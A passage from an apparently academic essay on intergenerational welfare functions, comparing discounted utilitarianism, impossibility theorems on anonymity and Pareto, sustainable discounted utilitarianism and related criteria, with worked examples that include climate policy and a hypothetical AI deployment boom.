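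Under the related overtaking criterion, x is better only if its running total is strictly higher at every date from some point on. The catching-up and overtaking criteria differ on the streams (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …). The first stream's total is higher after odd-numbered generations and equal after even-numbered ones, so the first stream is better under catching-up, but overtaking does not rank the two.

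Neither criterion can rank (2, 0, 2, 0, …) against (1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …). The running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, … and 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, …, so the stream with the higher total changes every generation. One fix is to compare totals only at regular intervals. If the comparison is made after generations 2, 4, 6 and so on, the second stream is always one unit ahead and ranks higher. But the first stream is always one unit ahead after generations 1, 3, 5 and so on, and there is no good reason to choose one set of generations over the other.

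Another repair uses discounting. In *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, Jonsson and Voorneveld (2014) discount the differences between two streams and let the discount factor β approach 1. For this pair, the discounted difference is (1 − β)/(1 + β), which shrinks to zero, so the streams are ranked equally good, which seems right. But Nakamura notes that this approach also gives up a complete ranking, so it leaves other pairs undecided.

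### Why anonymity has to stop at finite swaps

Strong anonymity, which also covers rearrangements of infinitely many generations, looks like a natural next step for anyone who thinks dates are irrelevant. But it contradicts strong Pareto, as two streams are enough to prove:

x = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

y = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

The stream y is better than x by strong Pareto, because the first generation gains and nobody loses. Yet y is also a rearrangement of x. Every 0 in x moves two places later, from generations 1, 3, 5, … to generations 3, 5, 7, …. The 1 of generation 2 moves to generation 1, and every other 1 moves two places earlier. Every entry of x has exactly one new place, and the result is y, so the two streams are equally good by strong anonymity. This could not happen if there were a last generation, because the final 0 could not move two places later.

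Most economists respond by keeping the finite version of anonymity. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, think this concedes too much. Ramsey held that a generation's position in time is irrelevant, but catching-up and overtaking add up utilities in order of time, and a different order can change the ranking. For example, swapping every odd-numbered generation with the next one turns (1, 0, 1, 0, …) into (0, 1, 0, 1, …) and vice versa, yet catching-up always favours the stream that starts with 1. Goodman and Lederman want the ranking of two streams to stay the same when both are rearranged in the same way, however many generations move, a condition they call permutation invariance. Unlike strong anonymity, it is consistent with strong Pareto.

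Strong Pareto and permutation invariance together rule out a complete ranking, as the philosopher Amanda Askell showed in 2018. Let a be the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and b be (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Swapping each pair of neighbours turns a into b and b into a, so neither can be better, and a complete ranking must treat them as equal. Now lower the first generation in a from 1 to 0. By strong Pareto, the new stream is worse than a, and therefore worse than b. But the generations with 1s in the new stream and those with 1s in b still form two infinite sets with no overlap. A rearrangement that exchanges these sets turns each stream into the other, so by permutation invariance b must also be worse than the new stream, which is a contradiction.

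Goodman and Lederman accept that some pairs have no ranking. Their rule subtracts one stream from the other, generation by generation, and adds up the differences. A stream is better only if the sum is positive regardless of the order of addition. Sacrifice minus Steady gives −1, +1, +1, …, and Steady minus Depletion gives −3, +1, +1, …. Both sums grow without limit in any order, so the running examples keep their ranking without using dates. For streams with finitely many different utility levels, Goodman and Lederman prove that no rule can rank more pairs if it satisfies strong Pareto, permutation invariance and one further condition. This condition is that mixing both streams with a third in the same proportions never reverses their order.

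### The impossibility results in order

The best-known theorems require only finite anonymity.

Peter Diamond (1965) proved that when each generation's utility can take any value from 0 to 1, no complete ranking of infinite utility streams satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and the continuity condition that Koopmans also used.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson (1980) kept the same range of utilities but dropped continuity, and proved that a complete ranking can satisfy both anonymity and strong Pareto. His proof starts with the pairs that these two conditions rank and uses a lemma that any such partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. The lemma depends on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking. The proof therefore does not show how the complete ranking orders any pair that the two conditions leave unranked.

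Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra (2003) proved, without assuming continuity, that no numerical function satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* uses their technique.

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, …. For any number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which generation n has utility 1 if qₙ is below r, and 0 otherwise.

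2. Raise one generation in x(r) from 0 to 1 and call the result x⁺(r). By strong Pareto W must give x⁺(r) a higher value than x(r), so there is a gap between the two values.

3. Take a larger number s. Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so x(s) has all the 1s of x(r) and infinitely many more. It is therefore better than x⁺(r) as well. (The extra 1 in x⁺(r) may belong to a generation that has 0 in x(s). In that case, first swap it with a generation whose fraction lies between r and s, which anonymity permits.) The gap for s thus lies entirely above the gap for r.

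4. Every gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps overlap, so each number r gets a fraction of its own. But there are not enough fractions. A list can include all of them, and no list can include all the numbers between 0 and 1.

Diamond's theorem follows from this one. If a ranking is continuous and satisfies strong Pareto, every stream is exactly as good as some constant stream (c, c, c, …), and c can serve as the original stream's numerical value.

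Svensson's ranking can still exist because a ranking need not assign numbers to futures. In 2003 Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured that nobody could describe such a ranking explicitly, even if it only had to satisfy weak Pareto. William Zame (2007) showed that a complete ranking with anonymity and strong Pareto implies the existence of a non-measurable set, a set so irregular that it has no well-defined length. Luc Lauwers (2010) derived a non-Ramsey set, which is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has infinite subsets both inside and outside the collection. Instead of strong Pareto, he needed only the weaker condition that a future is better when infinitely many generations gain and none loses. Both results again require only two utility levels. Mathematicians can obtain such sets only through the axiom of choice or something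 like it, so no official could apply the ranking to a list of policies.

According to *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams*, Walter Bossert and colleagues proved in 2007 that complete rankings still exist when the Pigou-Dalton condition is added to the other two basic conditions. Their proof is also non-constructive.

### What survives under weaker conditions

A planner who wants a usable function can require a condition weaker than strong Pareto. Theorists have studied a series of weaker versions, which differ in how many generations have to gain, with none losing, before a future must count as better. The table combines results from *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* with later work by Dubey and Laguzzi.

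| Version of Pareto | Who has to gain | Does a function with anonymity exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | One generation | No |
| Infinite | Infinitely many generations | No |
| Upper asymptotic | Some fixed share of the first N, for endlessly many N | No |
| Lower asymptotic | Some fixed share of the first N, for every large N | Only with finitely many utility levels |
| Density-one | A share of the first N that approaches 100% | Only with finitely many utility levels |
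| Almost weak | All but finitely many generations | Only if the levels contain no copy of the integers |
| Weak | Every generation | Only if the levels contain no copy of the integers |
| Uniform | Every generation, by at least some fixed amount | Yes, for bounded utilities |

A copy of the integers is a set of levels that continues in steps without end, both upwards and downwards. A continuous scale from 0 to 10 contains one (…, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 8.75, …), but a scale from 0 to 10 in hundredths does not, because it has only 1,001 levels. Since nobody can measure welfare to unlimited precision, a planner would probably lose little by rounding. Rounding makes it possible to satisfy the conditions in the middle rows of the table, but never strong Pareto.

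Dubey and Laguzzi construct a function for the almost weak version when utilities are 1, 2, 3 and so on. It ranks a stream higher if fewer generations live at the lowest level. If the numbers are equal and finite, it compares the next level up, and so on. If both streams have infinitely many generations at the level being compared, they tie. The function satisfies even strong anonymity, because it only counts the generations at each level. It also satisfies stationarity, one of the axioms from which Koopmans derived discounting. It avoids discounting because the trade-off between two generations can depend on the others. For example, if infinitely many generations live at level 1, higher levels don't matter.

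This function ranks the running examples differently from catching-up. Steady has nobody at level 4, Sacrifice has one generation there, and Depletion has infinitely many, so Steady comes first and Sacrifice second. Equal treatment of dates therefore doesn't settle whether the first generation should make the sacrifice. The function is also insensitive to some improvements. It ranks Depletion equal to (4, 4, 4, …), although Depletion's first generation has twice as much.

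Nakamura weakens Pareto to the uniform version and stays closer to utilitarianism. His function is the Cesàro average, the value that the average of the first T utilities approaches as T grows. It is 6 for Sacrifice, 5 for Steady and 4 for Depletion, the same values that the discounted scores approach as β goes to 1. Nakamura proves that, among streams with such an average, it gives the only complete ranking that satisfies uniform Pareto, anonymity, continuity and two further conditions. The first is that adding the same amount to the same generation in both streams does not change their order. For the second, suppose both streams are cut off after T generations and each is continued at its own average so far. If one stream's modified version is at least as good as the other's for every sufficiently large T, the original stream must also be at least as good as the other.

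Some streams have no such average. Suppose one generation lives at 0, the next two at 1, the next four at 0, the next eight at 1, and so on. The running average then swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Nakamura shows that explicit functions can still rank all bounded streams. One assigns each stream the lowest value to which its discounted score keeps returning as β approaches 1. A planner who requires anonymity, continuity and only the uniform version of Pareto can therefore have a complete ranking and a formula for it.

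A severe drawback of the long-run average is that the welfare of any finite number of generations has no effect on it. A stream with a million generations at 0 followed by 6 forever scores 6, and so ranks above Steady. The remote future therefore determines the ranking, whereas under discounted utilitarianism the present does.

A planner can instead keep strong Pareto and give up anonymity. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, describe an explicit, complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, Pigou-Dalton and a stronger condition called strong equity. Strong equity means that a gain to the worse-off of two generations outweighs any loss to the better-off one, as long as the better-off one remains better off. The ranking works only if every set of utility levels has a lowest member, as is true of the levels 1, 2, 3, …. To compare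 two utility streams, it starts at the lowest level and checks the generations in order of time. The first generation that is at or below that level in one stream and above it in the other decides the comparison. If there is none, the search moves to the next level.

Steady again comes first, because it is the only one of the three with nobody at 4. Depletion beats Sacrifice because generation 1 is the first generation to live at 4 under one and above 4 under the other, and it is above 4 under Depletion. This holds even though every later generation lives at 4 under Depletion. By the same rule, (7, 3) is better than (3, 7). The ranking is very egalitarian about levels of welfare, but it breaks ties in favor of earlier generations.

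### How much equal weight demands of the present

In 1967 the economist James Mirrlees calculated that people should save up to about half of their income if all generations count equally. The simple case in which capital always earns 4% a year gives similar numbers. With δ = 0, people should save 1/η of their income, which is a third at η = 3 and half at η = 2. At η = 1 they would have to save everything. There is then no best plan, because postponing a little more consumption always improves the outcome, but consuming nothing forever is the worst outcome.

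John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that maximizing the utilitarian sum may require heavy sacrifices from poorer generations to benefit later ones that are much better off. He did not want to solve this by discounting, because he thought a theory that needs a time preference to avoid bad results probably started from the wrong conception of justice.

With an endless future, the sacrifice demanded of the first generation has no upper limit. In the stream (0, 5.1, 5.1, …), the first generation loses everything so that each later one gains a tenth of a unit over Steady. This stream is better than Steady under the catching-up criterion, because its total is higher from the 52nd generation onward. Nakamura's conditions imply the same ranking, since they imply that it does not matter which generation receives a given amount of utility. Moving 0.05 units from each of the next 101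 generations to the first therefore leaves the stream equally good, and everyone then has at least 5.05, which is better than Steady by uniform Pareto. The same argument works for a gain of a thousandth of a unit if more generations contribute, and an endless future always has enough of them.

Raising η, the usual reply to Arrow's version of the objection, again fails when the sacrifice is for survival. If people delay superintelligence by a year to lower the risk of annihilation, those who die during that year lose their chance at a much longer life. No value of η changes how that loss compares with the gain in safety, because both concern whole lives rather than extra consumption.

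Derek Parfit gave a better reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that if no generation has a duty to give up more than a certain amount, people should state that limit directly instead of discounting later lives, because a discount also excuses harming those who come later. In the running examples, excusing the first generation from the one-unit loss in Sacrifice requires a β below 0.5. But at any such β, Depletion scores above Steady, so the first generation may also take three extra units for itself and leave every later generation one unit poorer. A limit on duties would let the first generation refuse the loss in Sacrifice without also allowing it to enrich itself at later generations' expense.

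Parfit's reply does not change the ranking of futures, so a government could agree that a long delay leads to the best future and still have no duty to choose it. Those who find this unacceptable can change the ranking, for example by giving more weight to people who are worse off, whenever they live. Sacrifice may then be worse than Steady because its first generation is the poorest, but this approach would not justify Depletion.

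### If the future is very long but finite

A future shaped by advanced AI could be very long but finite. Ord's 10,000 centuries, for example, contain about 33,000 generations of 30 years each. If the future is certain to end, the plain sum of welfare across generations is explicit, complete and continuous, and it satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto. None of the impossibility theorems applies, because each depends on streams in which infinitely many generations can gain or change places. The theorems are therefore a poor argument for discounting the welfare of people in a finite future.

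Catching-up ranks one stream at least as high as another if its total is at least as high at every horizon beyond some point, so a planner who expects humanity to last past that point need not know when it will end. In the running examples, the order is the same at every horizon from five generations on, so the date would matter only to a planner who expected humanity to end within about 150 years. Where catching-up does not rank two streams, the difference between them may be tiny. The totals of (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) never differ by more than one unit, out of some 33,000. The difference can also be large, as it is between a constant 0.5 and a stream that alternates between ever longer stretches at 0 and at 1. Their totals repeatedly overtake each other, and the gap at its widest is about a sixth of the number of generations so far. The choice then depends on when humanity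 is likely to end, so the planner needs probabilities for the possible dates.

Criteria designed for infinite streams can badly mislead a planner whose future is finite. If the first of 33,000 generations loses 5 units so that each later generation gains 0.0001, the gains total only about 3.3 units, which does not justify the loss. Catching-up and the Cesàro average both rank this as an improvement, because they include generations that will never exist. The Cesàro average is more misleading because it ignores what happens in any finite period, which here is the whole future. The demandingness objection still applies almost fully in a finite future. With 33,000 generations, maximizing the sum still requires the first to give up a whole unit if each of the others gains slightly more than 1/33,000 of a unit.

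The infinite results return if the planner is not certain that civilization will end. Even a one-in-a-million chance of an endless future makes the expected total infinite for Steady, Sacrifice and Depletion. A yearly extinction hazard that never falls below some fixed positive level prevents this, because the expected number of future generations is then finite. An infinite expected total is harder to rule out for a civilization that keeps making itself safer, because its chance of surviving forever is positive if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough.

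## Welfare functions built to protect later generations

Since the 1970s, several economists have proposed welfare functions that compromise between discounted utilitarianism, under which the nearest generations can determine how outcomes rank, and the long-run average, which depends only on the most distant generations. Most keep a discount factor but limit how much the present generation can gain at the expense of later ones. Basu and Mitra's theorem applies to them too, so each violates anonymity or strong Pareto, and some violate both.

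### A separate weight for the long run

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky, in *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997), works from two conditions that she introduced in 1996. The first forbids a dictatorship of the present, and so rules out discounted utilitarianism when utilities are bounded. The second forbids a dictatorship of the future, in which changing the utilities of any finite number of generations never changes the ranking. This rules out ranking outcomes by long-run average utility. She also requires a complete numerical ranking that satisfies strong Pareto.

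A weighted sum of two functions is enough to meet all of this:

W = (1 − λ) × D + λ × L

D is the rescaled discounted sum, L is the level that utilities approach in the long run, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. D rises whenever any generation gains, so the function satisfies strong Pareto, and L gives the distant future weight however small β is. Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, explains adding L to D by analogy with a finite future, where a planner could give generations declining weights and then add extra weight for the last one.

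With β = 0.6 and λ = 0.25, Sacrifice (4, 6, 6, …) scores 0.75 × 5.2 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.4, Depletion (8, 4, 4, …) scores 0.75 × 5.6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.2, and Steady scores 5. Depletion ranked first under plain discounting and now ranks second. Steady beats Depletion only if λ exceeds 3/8, but the axioms require only that λ lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Chichilnisky also proves a converse. If a continuous ranking meets her conditions, and the rate at which one generation's utility trades off against another's never depends on how well off they are, then the ranking must be a sum of this kind. The weights in D need not shrink by a constant factor, however. The formula leaves L unspecified for streams such as (1, 0, 1, 0, …), which approach no level. She extends L to these streams with a theorem that guarantees an extension exists but does not identify one. A planner could instead use the lowest level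 to which utilities keep returning, which is explicit but breaks the condition on trade-offs.

She illustrates the effect of the extra term with an economy that cannot function without trees. Each of the first N generations must give up a little to maintain the forest. If they don't, the trees die out K generations later and utility is zero from then on. For every discount factor, some values of N and K make the discounted sum highest when the forest dies. If the extra term gives the long run enough weight, the best plan keeps the forest alive.

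However, there may be no best plan. Suppose each generation has a utility of 5, and all later generations can have 6 once a single generation accepts 3. At β = 0.6, this loss slightly outweighs the later gains in the discounted sum, but L rises from 5 to 6 no matter which generation makes the sacrifice. The score is 5.10 if the first generation makes it, 5.16 if the second does, and 5.20 if the third does. Each further delay raises the score towards 5.25, but if no generation ever makes the sacrifice, L stays at 5 and the score drops to 5.

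The same example shows why later planners abandon the plan. The generation that was supposed to make the sacrifice faces the same choice as the first, and under the same function it does better by leaving the sacrifice to a later generation. If every generation does this, the result is Steady, which is worse than any of the plans they abandoned. Stationarity fails because postponing a choice shrinks the weight of D and leaves the weight of L unchanged. Today's planner would want a generation two steps ahead to choose Steady over Depletion, but that generation, using the same λ, would choose Depletion.

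In a model of a renewable resource, Chichilnisky reports that a best plan exists only if the discount rate falls to zero over time. The best plan then approaches the highest level of utility that can last forever, which she calls the green golden rule. Plans that weight all generations equally over a long but finite horizon also stay near that level for more of the time as the horizon lengthens. She regards the falling rate as an advantage, because people seem to discount that way. She cites studies, which she calls tentative, in which people apply yearly rates of 15% or more to projects a few years off and about 2% to those a century away. She suggests weights of the form tᴷ, with K negative. Their total is finite only if K is below −1, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though she writes that it is always finite.

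A falling discount rate gives the example above a best plan again, but it doesn't ensure that anyone carries the plan out. With K = −2, generation t gets weight 1/t², and the best plan is for the fifth generation to pay. But if the fifth generation then counts itself as the first, its best plan is for the generation four after it to pay. If each chosen generation restarts the count in this way, the payment is postponed forever.

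Although neither the present nor the remote future dictates the ranking, the function also gives very little weight to the generations in between. At β = 0.6 and λ = 0.25, a famine that cut welfare from 5 to 0 for every generation from the 21st to the 10,000th would lower Steady's score by about 0.0001.

### Hammond Equity for the Future

Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden limit the present's claims in a different way. Their condition, Hammond Equity for the Future, takes its name from the economist Peter Hammond, whose original condition gives priority to the worse-off of two people. Theirs compares the present generation with everyone who comes later. Take four utility levels with a > b > d > c. The condition requires that

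(b, d, d, d, …) be at least as good as (a, c, c, c, …)

Moving from the second stream to the first takes a − b from the present and gives d − c to every later generation, with the present still better off than its successors. The condition requires that this move never be judged a worsening, however large the present's loss is compared with each successor's gain. Dietz and Asheim (2012), in *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, argue that both utilitarians and egalitarians can accept the condition. The undiscounted total rises, because the loss is finite and infinitely many generations gain, and inequality falls. If the future were finite, the total could fall, and only the egalitarian argument would remain.

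The condition ranks Steady above Depletion if we also assume that a permanent gain for every generation after the first is an improvement. The condition makes (5, 4.9, 4.9, …) at least as good as (8, 4, 4, …), and the added assumption makes Steady better than (5, 4.9, 4.9, …). The condition does not apply to the choice between Sacrifice and Steady, because the generation that gives something up in Sacrifice ends up worse off than its successors.

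Discounted utilitarianism violates the condition at every β below 1, since a large enough loss to the present always outweighs a small permanent gain. At β = 0.9, for example, (8, 4, 4, …) scores 4.4 and (5, 4.1, 4.1, …) scores 4.19. To allow the condition, Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden drop Koopmans's requirement that later generations cannot affect the trade-off between the first two.

Suppose the first two generations can have either (8, 4) or (5, 5). If everyone after them will live at 12, both generations are poor compared with their successors, and the usual reasons for giving the earlier one some priority apply. If everyone after them will live at 5, choosing (8, 4) makes the first generation the richest there will ever be and the second the poorest. A planner concerned about decline wants to treat the two cases differently, but Koopmans's condition requires the same ranking in both.

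A future's score, V(u, w), still depends only on the present generation's utility, u, and the score of what follows, w. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden require V(u, w) = w whenever u is greater than w. Many functions meet this requirement, and they can rank Sacrifice and Steady differently because the axioms do not fix how much a poor present should count against a rich future.

### Sustainable discounted utilitarianism

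In 2010 Asheim and Mitra proposed the member of this family that stays closest to ordinary discounting. Write Wₜ for the score of the future from generation t onward. Then

- Wₜ = (1 − β)uₜ + βWₜ₊₁ if uₜ is at most Wₜ₊₁
- Wₜ = Wₜ₊₁ if uₜ is greater than Wₜ₊₁

A generation gets its usual weight if it is worse off than its future, and no weight if it is better off. This comparison makes sense only because the factor (1 − β) puts utilities and scores on the same scale.

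For a stream that eventually becomes constant, the calculation starts at the constant part and works backwards. In Sacrifice, the future after the first generation scores 6. The first generation is at 4, which is lower, so the stream scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2. Steady scores 5 at every step. In Depletion, the future scores 4 and the first generation is at 8, which is higher, so the stream scores 4. From best to worst, the order is Sacrifice, Steady, Depletion, the same as under catching-up.

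A less regular stream, (6, 9, 5, 7, 7, …), takes more steps:

1. From the fourth generation on, everyone is at 7, so the score is 7.
2. The third generation is at 5, below 7, which gives 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2.
3. The second generation is at 9, above 6.2, so it gets no weight and the score stays at 6.2.
4. The first generation is at 6, just below 6.2, which gives 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 6.2 = 6.12.

Discounted utilitarianism gives the same stream a score of 6.79. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism never gives a higher score than discounted utilitarianism, and the two give the same score when utility never falls. If utility never rises, the sustainable version's score is the lowest level that the stream reaches or approaches.

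Under this function, a misfortune can count the same whenever it happens. Suppose everyone lives at 6 except for one generation at 4. The stream scores 5.2 whether that generation is the first or the thousandth, because everyone before it is above 5.2 and no discounting takes place. Passing a loss to later generations therefore gains nothing. In the earlier example, where a society could move from 5 to 6 if one generation accepted 3, the score is 4.8 whichever generation accepts the 3. A planner using this function would prefer to stay at 5, and later planners would agree, because without uncertainty the function satisfies stationarity.

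The same feature means that, with one bad generation a thousand steps away, the 999 generations before it could all fall from 6 to 5.3 without changing the score. Strong Pareto therefore fails on a large scale, even though the future being protected is at 6 in every generation but one. Anonymity fails too, since (5, 4, 6, 6, …) scores 5.12 and (4, 5, 6, 6, …) scores 4.96.

### The Calvo criterion and sustainable growth

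Guillermo Calvo had analysed a related idea in 1978. Each generation cares about its own utility and, with discounting, about that of its descendants, so its welfare is the discounted sum from its own date onward. The Calvo criterion gives a stream the lowest of these sums:

W = the minimum over t of (1 − β)(uₜ + βuₜ₊₁ + β²uₜ₊₂ + …)

For Sacrifice, the sum is 5.2 from the first generation's date and 6 from every later one, so the score is the lower of the two, 5.2. For Depletion, the sum is 5.6 from the first date and 4 from every later one, so the score is 4. Steady scores 5. These scores match those under sustainable discounted utilitarianism, but the two functions differ on less simple streams. The Calvo score of (6, 9, 5, 7, 7, …) is 6.2, which is the sum from the third generation's date. If the first generation fell from 6 to 5, the Calvo score would still be 6.2, while the score under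 sustainable discounted utilitarianism would drop from 6.12 to 5.72.

The Calvo criterion meets Hammond Equity for the Future, but its ranking of two futures can depend on a generation they share. If a generation with utility 0 is added before both Steady and Depletion, the stream with Steady scores 3 and the one with Depletion scores 3.36. The added generation has the lowest welfare in both streams, so its welfare sets the score, and that welfare is higher under Depletion because its children receive a windfall. Its planner therefore chooses Depletion, but once that generation is gone, a planner using the same criterion prefers Steady.

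John Roemer, partly in work with Humberto Llavador and Joaquim Silvestre, has argued for a guarantee that welfare keeps growing. The planner picks a growth rate g per generation and looks for the highest starting level Λ at which welfare never falls below the growth path:

uₜ ≥ Λ × (1 + g)ᵗ for every t, counting the present generation as t = 0

This rule has no discount factor. With g = 0, it scores each path only by the welfare of its worst-off generation, giving Steady 5 and both Sacrifice and Depletion 4. A positive g requires the present generation to accept less than its descendants will have, which Roemer justifies by arguing that people want their descendants to live better than they do. With g = 10% and a future of only ten generations, Sacrifice scores 2.54, Steady 2.12 and Depletion 1.70, because the last generation now determines the score in all three.

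If the future is endless and utility has a ceiling, no positive growth path can last, and every stream scores 0. The rule therefore suits plans with a finite horizon better. Even for those plans, a single generation determines the score, so gains to any other generation don't change it.

### A test on climate policy

Dietz and Asheim applied sustainable discounted utilitarianism to the 2007 version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the world economy and the climate. Without climate damage, consumption per person in the model would grow from about $6,700 in 2005 to $26,000 in 2105 and more than $80,000 in 2205. Utility would then never fall, so the new function would agree exactly with ordinary discounting. The two can differ only if climate damage or failing productivity makes some generation poorer than the one before it.

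To see how often that might happen, they treated eight of the model's parameters as uncertain and ran it with 1,000 sets of values. They kept six of Nordhaus's probability distributions and changed two. Their distribution for warming gives a 3% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 6.3°C or more, compared with about 0.1% in Nordhaus's. They also let damage rise much faster at high temperatures. In their average case, 5°C of warming costs about 7% of output, but with the damage parameter three standard deviations higher, it costs about 25%.

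They compared business as usual with limiting carbon dioxide to 2 or 1.5 times its pre-industrial concentration. They set η at 2 and δ at 2% a year, which gives a β of 0.82 for each ten-year period. They expressed the results as changes in the constant level of consumption that would be as good as the whole consumption stream.

| Limit on carbon dioxide | Sustainable discounted utilitarianism | Discounted utilitarianism |
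|---|---|---|
| Twice pre-industrial | +4.70% | +0.20% |
| One and a half times | +3.83% | −0.67% |

Under ordinary discounting, the benefit of the looser limit is barely positive and that of the stricter one is negative, while both limits have large benefits under the sustainable version. The two functions give the same result at δ = 0, but the gap between them grows with the discount rate. As the rate rises towards 5%, the benefits of both limits turn negative under ordinary discounting but stay positive under the sustainable version.

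Very few of the 1,000 runs account for most of these averages. Under sustainable discounted utilitarianism, the looser limit raises equivalent consumption by 0.72% or less in 95% of the runs. For the overall average to be 4.70%, gains in the remaining 5% must average at least 80%. The result therefore depends on the probabilities that Dietz and Asheim gave to extreme warming and extreme damage, about which economists know least. Their calculation shows that the choice of function can matter a great deal once decline is possible, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Drastic action is also not always the best policy under this function. When Dietz and Asheim solved for the best policy at δ = 2%, emissions still rose for at least a century, though by less than under business as usual.

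To account for uncertainty, they scored each run separately and then averaged the scores. The alternative is to average each generation's utility across all runs first, but then the many prosperous runs hide the few disastrous ones, and the averaged stream may never decline. They rejected this partly because the people born after a climate disaster would be different individuals from those born without one, so nobody's prospects correspond to the average.

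A drawback of their method, which they illustrate with β = 0.5, is that a planner can reverse a choice without learning anything new. One policy keeps utility at 1 forever. The other keeps it at 1 for three periods, after which it is either 5 forever or 0 forever, with equal chances. Evaluated at the start, the second policy scores 1.5 in the good case. In the bad case it scores 0, because the generations at 1 are better off than their future and get no weight. The average is 0.75, so the planner chooses the safe policy. Two periods later, the good case scores 3 and the average is 1.5, so the planner prefers the gamble. The only change is that one generation at 1, rather than three, would get no weight in the bad case.

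### A boom followed by permanent decline

None of these economists applies the functions to AI, but they are well suited to assessing one possible policy. Suppose a government allows very fast deployment of AI systems. Three generations become much richer, but the loss of skills, institutions or control over important decisions then leaves every later generation slightly worse off than people are today. Using invented numbers, Boom (9, 9, 9, 4, 4, …) could represent this policy, and Steady could represent doing without the technology.

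| Function, with β = 0.6 where it applies | Steady | Sacrifice | Depletion | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted utilitarianism | 5 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Discounted sum plus limit, λ = 0.25 | 5 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Sustainable discounted utilitarianism | 5 | 5.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Calvo criterion | 5 | 5.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Roemer's rule, g = 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Ordinary discounting ranks Boom above Steady, and would still do so at β = 0.9, where Boom scores 5.4. Adding the limit term changes little, since λ would have to be about 0.75 before Steady came out ahead. Ruling out a dictatorship of the present therefore gives later generations only weak protection when the boom lasts for several generations. The last three functions rank Boom below Steady however long the boom lasts and however high utility climbs during it, provided the decline eventually comes.

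These welfare functions are less protective when the decline is only a risk. Suppose the policy leads to Boom with probability p and otherwise keeps everyone at 9 forever. If we average the scores, as Dietz and Asheim do, sustainable discounted utilitarianism gives the policy 9 − 5p, which beats Steady whenever p is below 80%. Under this function, a rich present cannot make up for a certain loss to later generations, but there is no extra penalty for putting their welfare at risk. A planner who finds an 80% risk of permanent decline unacceptable needs a separate view about risk, or a reason to think the decline would be much deeper than one unit.

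The functions can also rank a policy below an alternative even though it would make every generation better off than people are today. Suppose wellbeing is 5 today, and would be (9, 9, 9, 6, 6, …) for successive generations under fast deployment and (6, 6, 6, 7, 7, …) under slower deployment. Sustainable discounted utilitarianism scores the fast policy at 6 and the slow one at about 6.2. It gives no weight to the three generations at 9 because everyone after them is worse off, so the slow policy would still rank higher if those generations were at 90. Some readers will think the ranking is right in the original example, because one extra unit for every later generation eventually adds up to more than the nine units that the first three lose.

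### When gains to the present count for nothing

Critics can make the objection more simply with a gain that harms no one. Suppose the first generation doubles its utility, changing the stream from (4, 4, 4, …) to (8, 4, 4, …). Sustainable discounted utilitarianism, the Calvo criterion and Roemer's rule with g = 0 all value the stream at 4 before and after. Under these rules, a doctor who cured half the diseases of the present generation, with no effect on later ones, would not have increased social welfare.

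Dietz and Asheim concede that the function loses sensitivity to the present in such cases. They reply that some loss is unavoidable, because economists since Diamond have found conflicts between equity conditions and sensitivity to every generation. They add that undiscounted utilitarianism does worse over an endless future, since it gives the present no relative weight even when the present generation is the poorest. Under their function, a generation loses its weight only when it is better off than what follows, so one that sacrifices for richer descendants keeps its weight. They also believe, without offering evidence, that people would change their decisions if they thought they might leave later generations worse off than themselves.

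The reply works for conflicts, where the present generation's gain makes later generations worse off. It doesn't explain why a gain that harms no one should count for nothing, and a planner need not accept that. One remedy is to use the ordinary discounted sum to break ties. Depletion would then rank above (4, 4, 4, …) but still below Steady. The combined ranking is complete and explicit, and it satisfies both strong Pareto and Hammond Equity for the Future. However, a single number can no longer represent it. Basu and Mitra's argument about gaps shows this when applied to (c, c, c, …) and (c + 1, c, c, …) for every level c.

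Breaking ties helps only when a gain leaves no other generation worse off. If the first generation gains four units and each later generation loses a thousandth of a unit, the future (8, 3.999, 3.999, …) ranks below (4, 4, 4, …), as one would expect from Hammond Equity for the Future. That ranking is hard to defend if only 3,000 generations follow, since their losses then total just three units.

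## Weighting generations by how well off they are

Sustainable discounted utilitarianism protects later generations, but it still treats them differently because of their dates. At β = 0.6 it gives (5, 3, 6, 6, …) a score of 4.8 and (3, 5, 6, 6, …) a score of 4.56, although the two futures contain exactly the same welfare levels. Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, proposed a function that takes no account of dates. Economists who measure inequality within a society had long used weights that depend on a person's place in the income distribution, with the most weight on the poorest. Zuber and Asheim did the same with generations. Rank-discounted utilitarianism sorts the generations from worst off to best off and discounts by place in that order:

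W = (1 − β) × (u₍₁₎ + βu₍₂₎ + β²u₍₃₎ + …)

Here u₍₁₎ is the utility of the worst-off generation, u₍₂₎ that of the second worst off, and so on. Both futures become (3, 5, 6, 6, …) after sorting, so both score 0.4 × 3 + 0.24 × 5 + 0.36 × 6 = 4.56.

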